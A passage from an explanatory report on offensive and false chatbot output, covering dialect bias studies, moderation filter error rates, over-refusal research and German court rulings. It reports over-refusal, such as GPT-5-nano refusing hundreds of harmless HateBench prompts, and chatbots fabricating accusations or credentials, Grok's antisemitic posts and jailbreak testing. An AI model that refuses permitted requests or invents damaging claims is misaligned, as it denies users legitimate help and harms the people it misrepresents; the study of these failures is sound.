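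In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only a person's first name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names. This supports Hofmann and colleagues' explanation, because bias against a dialect is harder to notice than bias against names, which is well known and easy to audit. But the 77-point gap probably overstates the prejudice, because Törnberg's dialect texts included informal spellings such as "gon'" and were not compared with equally informal texts in standard English.

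These associations can also affect what a model writes. According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), three models underused the dialect's grammar when they wrote in it, and reproduced stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing.

### From the laboratory to the incidents

Experiments can identify possible causes of offensive output, but they do not establish which one caused a particular incident. The persona experiments most closely resemble the case of Grok's posts of July 2025, which also followed a change in instructions. Gehman and colleagues' results are also consistent with that case, since models tend to continue toxic text with more toxic text even when they are not instructed to match its tone. xAI's own ablations remain the best evidence about the episode, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

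Emergent misalignment fits the July posts less well, because a fault from training should appear with a new version of the model and persist when the operator removes a few lines from the prompt. Such a fault could still have made it easier for a prompt to elicit abuse from Grok, especially if xAI trained it on the "politically incorrect" statements that Musk had requested. To find out, xAI would have to compare the model's internal features before and after that training, as Wang and colleagues did in their experiments. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but this doesn't show that training gave it a new persona, because a model can repeat a name from a video game without any such internal change.

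Gemini's message to the student is harder to explain. Harmless text can lead to abusive replies at a low rate, and when millions of people use a chatbot, some of them will receive one. This makes the message less mysterious, but it doesn't explain why it appeared in that conversation. Google could rerun the shared conversation thousands of times on the same version of the model, with and without the questions about elder abuse, and compare the rates of abusive replies, but it has not published such a test.

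The experiments on generated text explain little about Lee Luda, because it did not compose its replies. Dialect prejudice does not explain the best-known incidents either, because those involved open insults. People harmed by dialect prejudice are also less likely to appear in an incident database. A job applicant whom a model marks down for dialect receives no offensive message to screenshot and has no second application in standard English for comparison.

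## Moderation methods and their measured error rates

Companies can act against offensive output at several points, from choosing the training text to deleting a post that people have already read. Every method lets some abuse through and suppresses some harmless text.

### Removing toxic training text

Developers can start by leaving abuse out of the training text. Most use simple rules that drop pages with certain web addresses or explicit profanity, but these remove only a small amount of harmful material, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Some developers instead score each text with a moderation filter. Google and its laboratory DeepMind have used Perspective API this way, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026).

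*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on text filtered to remove toxic content generated less of it but were also worse at recognising it. A chatbot needs to recognise toxic content to refuse a bigoted request or explain to a teenager why a joke is antisemitic.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether developers should leave some toxic text in training data. They trained a small open model, Olmo-1B, from scratch on several mixtures of cleaned web text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The amount of web text was the same in each mixture, and the 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of correcting each model and used Perspective API to score, from 0 to 100, how toxic its continuations of toxic prompts were.

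| Correction | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on preferred replies | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak activation steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong activation steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan text was much more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic after every correction in the table.

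The researchers propose that a model which has seen few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so a correction aimed at toxicity partly misses it, and that more examples make the representation more distinct. In support, they found that simple classifiers identified toxic text from the model's activations more accurately when its training had included 4chan.

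Steering became less effective again when more than 10% of the training data was 4chan text. Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained on 4chan text. Olmo-1B is much smaller than a commercial chatbot's model, so the best proportion of 4chan text for a large model could be quite different, or zero.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) speculates about why filtering training data works better for some dangers than others. Leaving out technical text about biological weapons can keep a model ignorant of them, but a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. As a compromise, *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful passages to explain the harm, so that the model still learns the history or science in them.

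Filters for training text often misclassify writing about abuse as abuse. The filter in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) did fairly well overall, but most of the harmless pages it rejected were reporting on harm. Using it would therefore remove some journalism about racism from the training data along with racist text.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on sentences from a large web archive. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not measure how much of all writing about either group the list would delete.

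The same list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans. It flags only sentences that contain a listed word, so nearly all of these must have contained a sexual term. The researchers treat the result as a bias against the region, but the sentences may have come from a few pornographic sites. In that case, the rate would be little evidence of how often the filter flags mentions of Central Americans elsewhere.

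### Safety training

In the usual form of safety training, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher. A shorter method skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. Li and colleagues used this method for the preferred replies in the table. Developers can also write their preferences down as rules and have a model judge replies against them. This costs less than paying people, and outsiders can read the rules if the developer publishes them, but any mistakes the judging model makes in applying the rules become part of the training.

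Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, measured how well language models resist requests for hate speech. They wrote three hostile prompts and three positive or neutral ones about each of 34 groups. They sent each prompt three times on its own and three times inside each of two known jailbreaks, for a total of 1,836 replies per model. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts and declined 6 times. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano produced none and declined 1,521 times.

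Only 918 of the prompts were hostile, so GPT-5-nano refused at least 603 requests for something neutral or kind. It gave 315 harmless answers, and 306 of the prompts were friendly requests without a jailbreak, so it probably answered those and refused nearly everything else. Few people lose anything when a model refuses a jailbreak prompt that asks for a compliment. Still, the test used only two jailbreaks, both from an earlier study, so a score of zero does not show how the model would handle a new one.

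The people who compare replies can pass their own tastes on to the reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American English and mainstream American English. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American English texts, and they often scored the mainstream version higher. A chatbot trained with such a reward model learns to avoid the dialect, which may be one source of the hidden dialect prejudice described earlier.

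### Over-refusal

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The best-known test for this, XSTest, contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It pairs these with harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) traces over-refusal to training updates that teach a model to refuse harmful requests but also change how it handles harmless requests that resemble them. For 70% to 84% of the over-refused examples, the resulting shift towards refusal outweighed the rest of the update's effect. The paper's predictions correlated only weakly with the observed changes (0.24 to 0.37), and it does not present this mechanism as the only cause.

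Newer tests show that refusing more is not the same as being safer. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, scores models with a statistic called Youden's J. In simplified form:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses either everything or nothing has a J of zero. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the test, and its J was close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J.

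*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Across all the models, refusing harmless instructions was almost uncorrelated with carrying out harmful ones, so the safest models had not become safe by refusing everything. Within the safest model families, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Neither test involved hate speech, and the rates could be higher for questions about religion or race, where harmless and hostile prompts share more vocabulary.

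### System prompts

An operator can use the system prompt to tell the model to be respectful, but the effect is uneven. In Li and colleagues' experiment, such an instruction barely changed how the cleanly trained model continued toxic openings. On ToxiGen, the collection of prompts about minority groups, it reduced the same model's score from 41.4 to 32.1. Olmo-1B had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may have treated the instruction as more text to continue.

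Further training does not guarantee that a model will follow instructions either. In the comparison of chat and reasoning models described earlier, an instruction not to produce toxic text made almost no difference to the reasoning models trained on worked examples.

The user's message, any retrieved pages and the model's own earlier replies can also override a system prompt, and nothing alerts the operator when this happens. Bad instructions in the prompt affect the model's output in the same way as good ones, which is why xAI's repairs in July 2025 consisted partly of deleting lines from the prompt.

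### From text to score to decision

A moderation filter works outside the chatbot, so it can catch a bad reply even when the chatbot's training and instructions have failed to prevent it. Its developer collects texts that people have labelled as offensive or harmless and trains a program to predict the labels. The program then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, often with a separate score for each category, such as insults, threats and attacks on a group.

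The operator must choose a threshold before using the score to moderate text. If the threshold is 0.7, the operator acts on every text that scores 0.7 or more, though not necessarily by deleting it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes services that delete clear cases automatically and send those near the threshold to a person. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective API, advises against leaving the decision entirely to the program.

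Jigsaw adjusted Perspective API's scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Real conversations contain far less toxicity, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a text is offensive. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention. It would therefore have missed an insult at the end of a long reply.

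Many newer filters are guard models, which are language models trained to label text according to a written policy. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes several, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a policy, so the operator has to write one. The operator can then change what the filter blocks by editing the policy, although a vague policy will produce erratic decisions.

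Operators can filter the prompt, the reply or both. A prompt filter acts before the model writes anything, but it cannot catch abuse that, like Zo's remark about the Quran, follows an innocent question. A reply filter can catch such abuse if it checks the reply together with the prompt.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Precision and recall, the two measures behind the F1 score in the image audits, also describe the errors of a text filter:

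recall = offensive texts flagged / all offensive texts

precision = offensive texts flagged / all texts flagged

A filter can have high recall but low precision when offensive texts are rare. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 are offensive, and a filter blocks 95% of the offensive replies and 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 offensive replies and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten of the replies it blocks are harmless.

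Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The rates given here for the low and high thresholds are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless replies flagged | Offensive replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

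Compared with the middle threshold, the high threshold blocks far fewer harmless replies but lets through four times as many offensive ones. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the middle threshold, someone who gets 20 harmless replies a day will have one blocked about every five days, which is a nuisance. On a public account, 200 missed offensive replies could include a false accusation that a million people read.

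Published tests can hide this problem because they usually contain far more offensive text than real traffic does. If half of the million replies were offensive, the same filter at the middle threshold would have a precision of 99%.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well hate speech filters perform on test datasets and on real tweets, using 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Filters were scored by average precision, which combines the precision at every level of recall into one figure. They averaged 87.2% on hand-written test sentences, 40% on the datasets researchers normally use, and 9.4% on the random tweets. Many of the false positives were rude tweets that attacked no group. Tweets differ from chatbot replies, and newer filters may do better, but offensive replies from a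 well-behaved chatbot are also rare, so filters face the same difficulty.

### How current filters compare

In a 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial filters on two collections of text, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Half of each collection was harmless. The rest of Civil Comments consisted of openly abusive reader comments, while the hateful texts in ToxiGen mostly used no slurs. One example from ToxiGen is the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin.

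| Filter | Open abuse: harmless texts flagged | Open abuse: hateful texts missed | Implicit hate: harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The fifth filter, OpenAI's, flagged 17.1% of the harmless comments and missed 25.6% of the abusive ones. The table omits it because its published error rates for ToxiGen are inconsistent with its published accuracy. The other four filters all missed far more hate when it contained no insults, so a company that advertises a filter's success on open abuse is reporting results for the easier task.

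These tests date from 2024. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 newer systems, including specialised guard models and general models such as GPT-5.4 prompted to judge each text. The best of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of harmful content with few false positives, and the guard models were typically about five times faster. Operators therefore don't need a large, expensive model to get good results on clear cases.

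But the test contained only clear cases, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content. They also tested hate speech only in prompts. Most of the hateful prompts were statements rather than requests, and the researchers expected models to agree without adding anything new. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most relevant task here, catching a chatbot's own hateful replies.

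Replies are harder to judge than prompts, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a new guard model. On three collections with labels for both, guard models of the same size did worse on the replies. Many adversarial prompts are easy to spot, but judging a reply requires telling whether the model under attack refused or complied. Across six collections of replies, gpt-oss-safeguard had an average F1 score of 80.9, compared with 65.6 for the largest ShieldGemma. This comparison comes from *HaloGuard 2.0*, whose own model competes with both, and it uses ShieldGemma scores from another competitor, Alibaba's Qwen team.

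Becker and colleagues tested nine filters on text that chatbots had written. The best, TweetHate, had a precision of 87% and a recall of 83%. OpenAI's current filter came close, with 82% and 85%. Their study repeated *HateBench* (2025), which had found that filters do worse on hate speech from newer models and suggested that those models' richer vocabulary was the cause. Becker and colleagues found the same pattern, with an F1 score for OpenAI's filter of 94 on text from GPT-3.5 and 66 on text from GPT-4. Part of that drop may have occurred because about 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful but only 30% of the GPT-4 texts were. A filter's precision falls when hate is rarer, even if the filter is equally good at recognising it.

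*xList-Hate* (2026) cites studies in which general language models disagreed markedly about whether the same text was hateful. An operator who switches models may therefore unintentionally change what users are allowed to read.

As of early December 2026, Perspective API is still running but will close at the end of the month. It stopped taking new users in February, and Google is not helping users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should never have relied on it so heavily, because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. None of the available replacements solves this problem. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and OpenAI can change the model behind its filter without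 changing the name.

### Whom the mistakes fall on

Moderation filters produce more false positives for some dialects than for others. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with hate speech labels in datasets used to train filters. A filter trained on such data learns to treat the dialect as a sign of hate speech, so it can block a friendly message because of its grammar.

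Names of groups can have the same effect. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's filter 400 texts about Jews, half of them harmless, and it flagged 385, which must include at least 185 of the harmless ones. Stranisci and colleagues audited three guard models, including Llama Guard. Among sentences that a training filter had already flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged more mentions of women than of men.

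A badly chosen threshold makes this worse. Becker and colleagues set each filter's threshold to give the best overall score on their data. Perspective API then correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." (The total exceeds the 486 texts they generated about each group, so the counts may include another dataset.) The original study did not have this problem, and the researchers attribute it to their thresholds. An operator who looked only at the overall score would not have noticed it.

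People who answer hatred, or describe having suffered it, often have to quote it, and filters tend to block their posts along with the original abuse. Filters also block reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as a sign of solidarity. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports that group members disagree with each other about posts containing such slurs, so asking them what a filter should allow may not produce a clear answer. In the study, Black people, LGBTQ people and women judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

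Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so the exact figures mean little. But the reasons they gave, such as their own history with a word, would apply in a larger group too. A filter that processes one sentence, with no information about the speaker, cannot settle a question on which the people concerned disagree. A chatbot's replies are slightly easier to moderate, because it belongs to no group and has no slur to reclaim. A filter can therefore be stricter with slurs in the chatbot's replies than in users' messages, as long as it allows quotation.

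### Other languages

Filters often fail in languages for which their developers had little data. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective API scored an abusive word 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. At almost any threshold, an operator would block the English word and publish the Hindi one. Scores can also be too high, as Perspective API rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

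Tonneau and colleagues found that the best filters had an average precision of 23.1% in five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Perspective API, however, scored only 10.1% on English tweets, compared with 37.7% on French ones. This may be partly because hate was especially rare in the English sample, at 0.4% of tweets.

The researchers also found that filters worked better in languages where the labelled data covered the groups that people actually attacked. The amount of labelled data in a language did not predict how well they worked. In English, much of the hatred was political, while the datasets concentrated on other targets. Filters did much better on tweets from India, where the datasets matched the real targets more closely. A large collection of racist Polish tweets might therefore be of limited use to an operator whose chatbot insults politicians in Polish.

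### Removal after publication

Operators can delete a chatbot's public posts after they appear. Usually a filter or a user's report flags a post for a moderator, who decides whether to delete it. Moderators can correct many of a filter's mistakes because they can read the whole thread and recognise a quotation or a joke.

Human review also takes a lot of work. Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much hate moderators would find if they reviewed the highest-scoring tweets each day. Reviewing 1% of all tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages. Reviewing 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most languages, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, reviewing 10% means reading 5.1 million tweets a day, which at 30 seconds per tweet would take more than 5,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Platforms might need fewer people if they used their private data, such as users'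 histories.

Companies often outsource human moderation. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of moderators outside the wealthy countries who earned as little as $1.80 an hour and developed serious mental health problems from what they had to read. Replacing moderators with filters avoids this harm but leads to the errors already described.

Deletion also comes too late for anyone who has already seen the post. Grok's claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz was still online after two days. A chatbot's operator has less excuse for such a delay than a social network has with its users' posts, because the operator controls the program that writes the text and can hold back a doubtful reply until someone has checked it. In a private chat, deletion usually doesn't help, because the only reader sees the reply as soon as it appears.

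### The case for looser moderation

Critics of strict moderation can use these studies to argue that if most of a filter's blocks are mistakes, many people lose harmless text so that a few are spared offensive text, and that those who lose it include the minorities the filter is supposed to protect. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. Their most common reasons for keeping a sentence included that it gave practical information or expressed a political opinion, such as a complaint about Democrats and immigration that all three guard models had marked as unsafe. The 91.3% figure overstates the error rate in ordinary use because the researchers had chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

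*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that someone who posts an AI-generated political image is expressing something, and that removing the image frustrates that person's interest in free speech. The paper concludes that platforms should apply the same rules whether or not AI made the content. This protects satire, but a network that would delete a racist post typed by a person should also delete the same post written with a chatbot.

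American law leaves much of the choice about what to moderate to companies. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that courts would probably strike down laws that regulate platforms' moderation, because the Constitution protects moderation as editorial judgment. On that reasoning, a government could not force a platform to publish abuse or to remove lawful insults.

Supporters of strict rules reply that loosening them also harms people. Hartmann and colleagues note that since 2024 platforms have cut moderation staff and relaxed their rules, while studies have found more toxic speech. The timing does not prove that the looser moderation caused the increase, since politics and the platforms' users changed in the same period. Companies may also have a financial reason to prefer loose rules. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds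 reduced the time they spent on social media and the number of advertisements they saw.

A higher threshold would not fix the worst errors. Perspective API missed three-quarters of the implicit hate in the 2025 audit, and raising its threshold would make it miss more while still blocking harmless sentences that score very high. Operators can do more to reduce both kinds of error by handling doubtful replies according to where they appear. They could hold a public reply for a person to check, and show a private one to an adult behind a warning.

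## German rulings on chatbot text as a company's own statement

When a chatbot makes a false accusation that no filter catches, the person accused can ask a court to forbid it. Between September 2025 and June 2026, German courts decided at least five cases about false or unwelcome text from AI systems. In three of them, the company argued that the words were not its own because a machine had produced them or they came from other people's websites.

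### Direct and indirect infringers

German civil law lets people demand an end to a statement that violates their rights. They don't have to prove fault, so it doesn't matter whether anyone at the company intended the statement or knew about it. Damages generally require fault, but these cases were about bans, so a responsibility gap is less of a concern than it would be in a claim for compensation.

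However, it matters a great deal whether the company is a direct or an indirect infringer. The judgment LG München I (2026) sets out the distinction (LG stands for Landgericht, a regional court). A direct infringer causes the violation by its own conduct, while an indirect infringer contributes to someone else's violation, for example by making a defamatory web page easier to find.

A search engine that lists links is normally an indirect infringer. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that such a search engine has to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation it can recognise at first glance. The court reasoned that people need search engines to make sensible use of the internet, and that a duty to check every page would threaten the search engines' existence.

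A company can also become directly liable for other people's words by adopting them as its own. This happens when a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think that the company had visibly taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice has told judges to be cautious about finding that a company has adopted content in this way.

In 2013 the same court held that the search terms Google's autocomplete function suggests as people type were Google's own content, but that Google normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. Companies have since tried to use this precedent to defend chatbots.

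### Grok's claim about Campact

On 6 August 2025, Grok's public account on X replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The reply included Campact, a campaign association, and attributed a high share of its money to the federal government. It cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and applied for an injunction against xAI.

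The Hamburg Regional Court granted it on 23 September in LG Hamburg (2025). The court considered the claim damaging to Campact's reputation in context, so xAI had to show it was true. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as false.

The judges then held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because users of X would still read it as a statement of fact. Grok described its own statements as fact-based, which would lead users to give them particular weight. As the operator of the account, xAI was responsible for what appeared on it, and had "at any rate" adopted the text by presenting it there.

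The court did not need to decide whether the post was xAI's own statement from the start or one it adopted, because xAI was liable either way. A company normally adopts a statement that somebody else has made, and it is hard to say who else made this one.

The order is a fairly weak precedent. Its reasoning on AI is only a few sentences long, and the court decided without an oral hearing, partly because the post was still online seven weeks after Grok wrote it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court could apply the traditional press rules because Grok had published the statement. That makes the case easier than one about a private chat.

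### Google's answer about two publishers

The Munich case produced a much fuller judgment. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overviews answer was "Yes", with claims that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The answer also included advice not to pay unjustified demands.

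The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced a similar answer.

In court, Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and that the publishers had not notified it of an obvious violation. It pointed to bad customer reviews, some describing unfulfilled subscriptions and unfriendly service. It also said the text no longer appeared.

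On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I rejected most of these arguments and held Google liable as a direct infringer. It gave two main reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement. The first was the overview's form. The system had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, which ran from a summary through the signs of the alleged scam to advice on what to do. Google had introduced this system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

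The judges considered the second reason more important: the overview made statements found in none of its sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious companies that the overview named. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business and did not mention the publishers.

The court then explained why Google could not rely on the rule for search engines. Links already make the internet usable, so an AI summary is convenient but not necessary. Google also cannot easily check whether a stranger's web page is accurate, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it draws on. Under the search engine rule, the publishers might also have had nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the accusation and Google would have had no duty to act unless the falsehood was obvious.

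Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a statement is not normally excused just because others can disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can violate someone's rights even if the article inside corrects it. The overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable, and it would be of little use if everyone had to check every link.

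The judgment is less strict than some summaries suggest about when a company must check a generated statement. The court said that one might consider requiring a check only after someone complains. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained and Google had still failed to compare the text with its sources. A company that corrects an error as soon as it hears of it might therefore still have a defence.

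### What the Munich court banned

LG München I ordered Google not to repeat eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. For each future violation, a court can fine Google up to €250,000 or detain its managers for up to six months. Google has not had to pay this sum for the original overview. The court also refused to limit the ban to Germany.

The change to the overview did not matter, because Google could not rule out that its system would generate the same claims again, and it had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if that happened. This is a serious problem for operators of language models, who can't be as sure that a removed claim won't reappear as a newspaper can when it deletes an article.

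The court analysed each claim separately as fact or opinion. People must usually tolerate true statements of fact, even harmful ones, but not false ones. Because the accusations were damaging, Google had to provide evidence for them, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough.

The court treated the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. It banned the remark anyway, mainly because the publishers had no connection with the dubious companies. It also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it. Nobody at Google had formed this view of the publishers, so the court considered the overview primarily a commercial product and at most secondarily an exercise of free speech.

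The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. It refused to ban the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because they had not disproved it and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. It also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means and collected debts, because it found no such statement in either overview. That is puzzling, since the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with a sentence that describes the business as a known scheme that does this. The judges may have read that sentence as describing the scheme, not the publishers.

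### A chatbot that invented medical titles

On 12 May 2026, two weeks before the Munich judgment, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on a chatbot that answered customers one at a time. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment, had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked the clinic's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. In two other answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

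The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers expressed no human decision. An outside firm had built the chatbot and, according to the clinic, trained it only on the clinic's own material, which contained no false titles. The clinic also said that nobody could establish whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the mistake.

The court rejected these arguments. It compared the chatbot to an online tool that assembles contracts automatically, whose output the Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the company behind it. The clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on its answers, so it was responsible under the law on unfair competition, which forbids misleading commercial practices. The chatbot was a technical tool, not a "third party" whose misconduct the clinic only had to prevent. The clinic also could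 not rely on the autocomplete precedent, because that kind of indirect liability no longer exists in this area of law.

The judges added that the clinic would have lost even under the more lenient rules. Anyone considering cosmetic surgery is likely to ask about a doctor's qualifications, so the clinic should have expected the question and the risk that the chatbot would invent an answer. They also rejected the claim that customers know chatbots make mistakes. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted.

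After the association complained, the clinic instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally about specialists and added a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". The court took these changes as evidence that the clinic had been in control all along and could easily have prevented the false answers. The filter probably also suppresses true answers, since the clinic's website had advertised some of its other doctors as specialists. Operators who fear liability have a reason to choose crude filters like this one, despite the false positives.

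### Two rulings in Google's favour

Google won the earliest of the five cases in September 2025, when the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an application by a group of doctors who objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges found the text, read as a whole, "ultimately not false". But they thought a false overview could unfairly obstruct a business, given Google's dominance in search. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes this as a possible way for companies to use competition law against false AI text, though the court did not have to apply that reasoning in this case.

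The more important disagreement came four days after the Munich judgment, in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company objected that Google's AI answers named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. The court dismissed the application, holding that a reasonably attentive user recognises the answers as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. Google therefore did not adopt the text and did not need to distance itself from it.

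The two courts also disagreed about control. The Munich court stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court stressed that the content of an answer depended on what other people had published and that Google did not select the sources. Both descriptions are partly right, because Google designs the system but does not decide on each answer.

The rulings conflict partly because different laws were involved. The perfume company relied on trade marks, which a company infringes only by using them in its own commercial communication. The facts also differed, since the Berlin answers summarised pages that did compare perfumes, while the Munich overview invented a connection. The Berlin reasoning would not fit an invented accusation well, because nobody else has published it. But the courts' views of what readers understand are hard to reconcile, and The Decoder's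 *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* concludes that the core question is still wide open.

### Objections and appeals

| Court | Area of law | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Competition | Application dismissed | Interim |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | Ban | Interim; finality listed as unknown |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | Ban | Full judgment; appeal allowed |
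| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Personality rights | Ban on most of the claims | Interim; Google announced an appeal |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Trade marks and unfair competition | Application dismissed | Interim |

Google announced its appeal on 12 June. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, quoted a spokesperson who said that the vast majority of overviews were accurate. Google also told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews works. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* objects that Google did not explain how it distinguishes the two.

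The two reasons in the Munich judgment lead to different answers about which overviews are Google's own statements. If an overview counts because it invents something, only faulty overviews are covered, which is close to Google's reading. If rewriting and rearranging the sources is enough, nearly every overview is covered, including one that faithfully repeats a defamatory web page. An appeal court could uphold the ban on the first ground alone.

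Google also suggested at the hearing that such liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence. The court's alternative of comparing each summary with its sources is technically plausible. But no automatic check will catch every error, and the court didn't specify in its judgment how good the check must be.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a post on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno argues that the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich courts reached the same conclusion under different statutes. This overstates the agreement, because the Frankfurt court only considered liability possible, and the post does not mention the Berlin ruling. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the Hamm judgment consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision.

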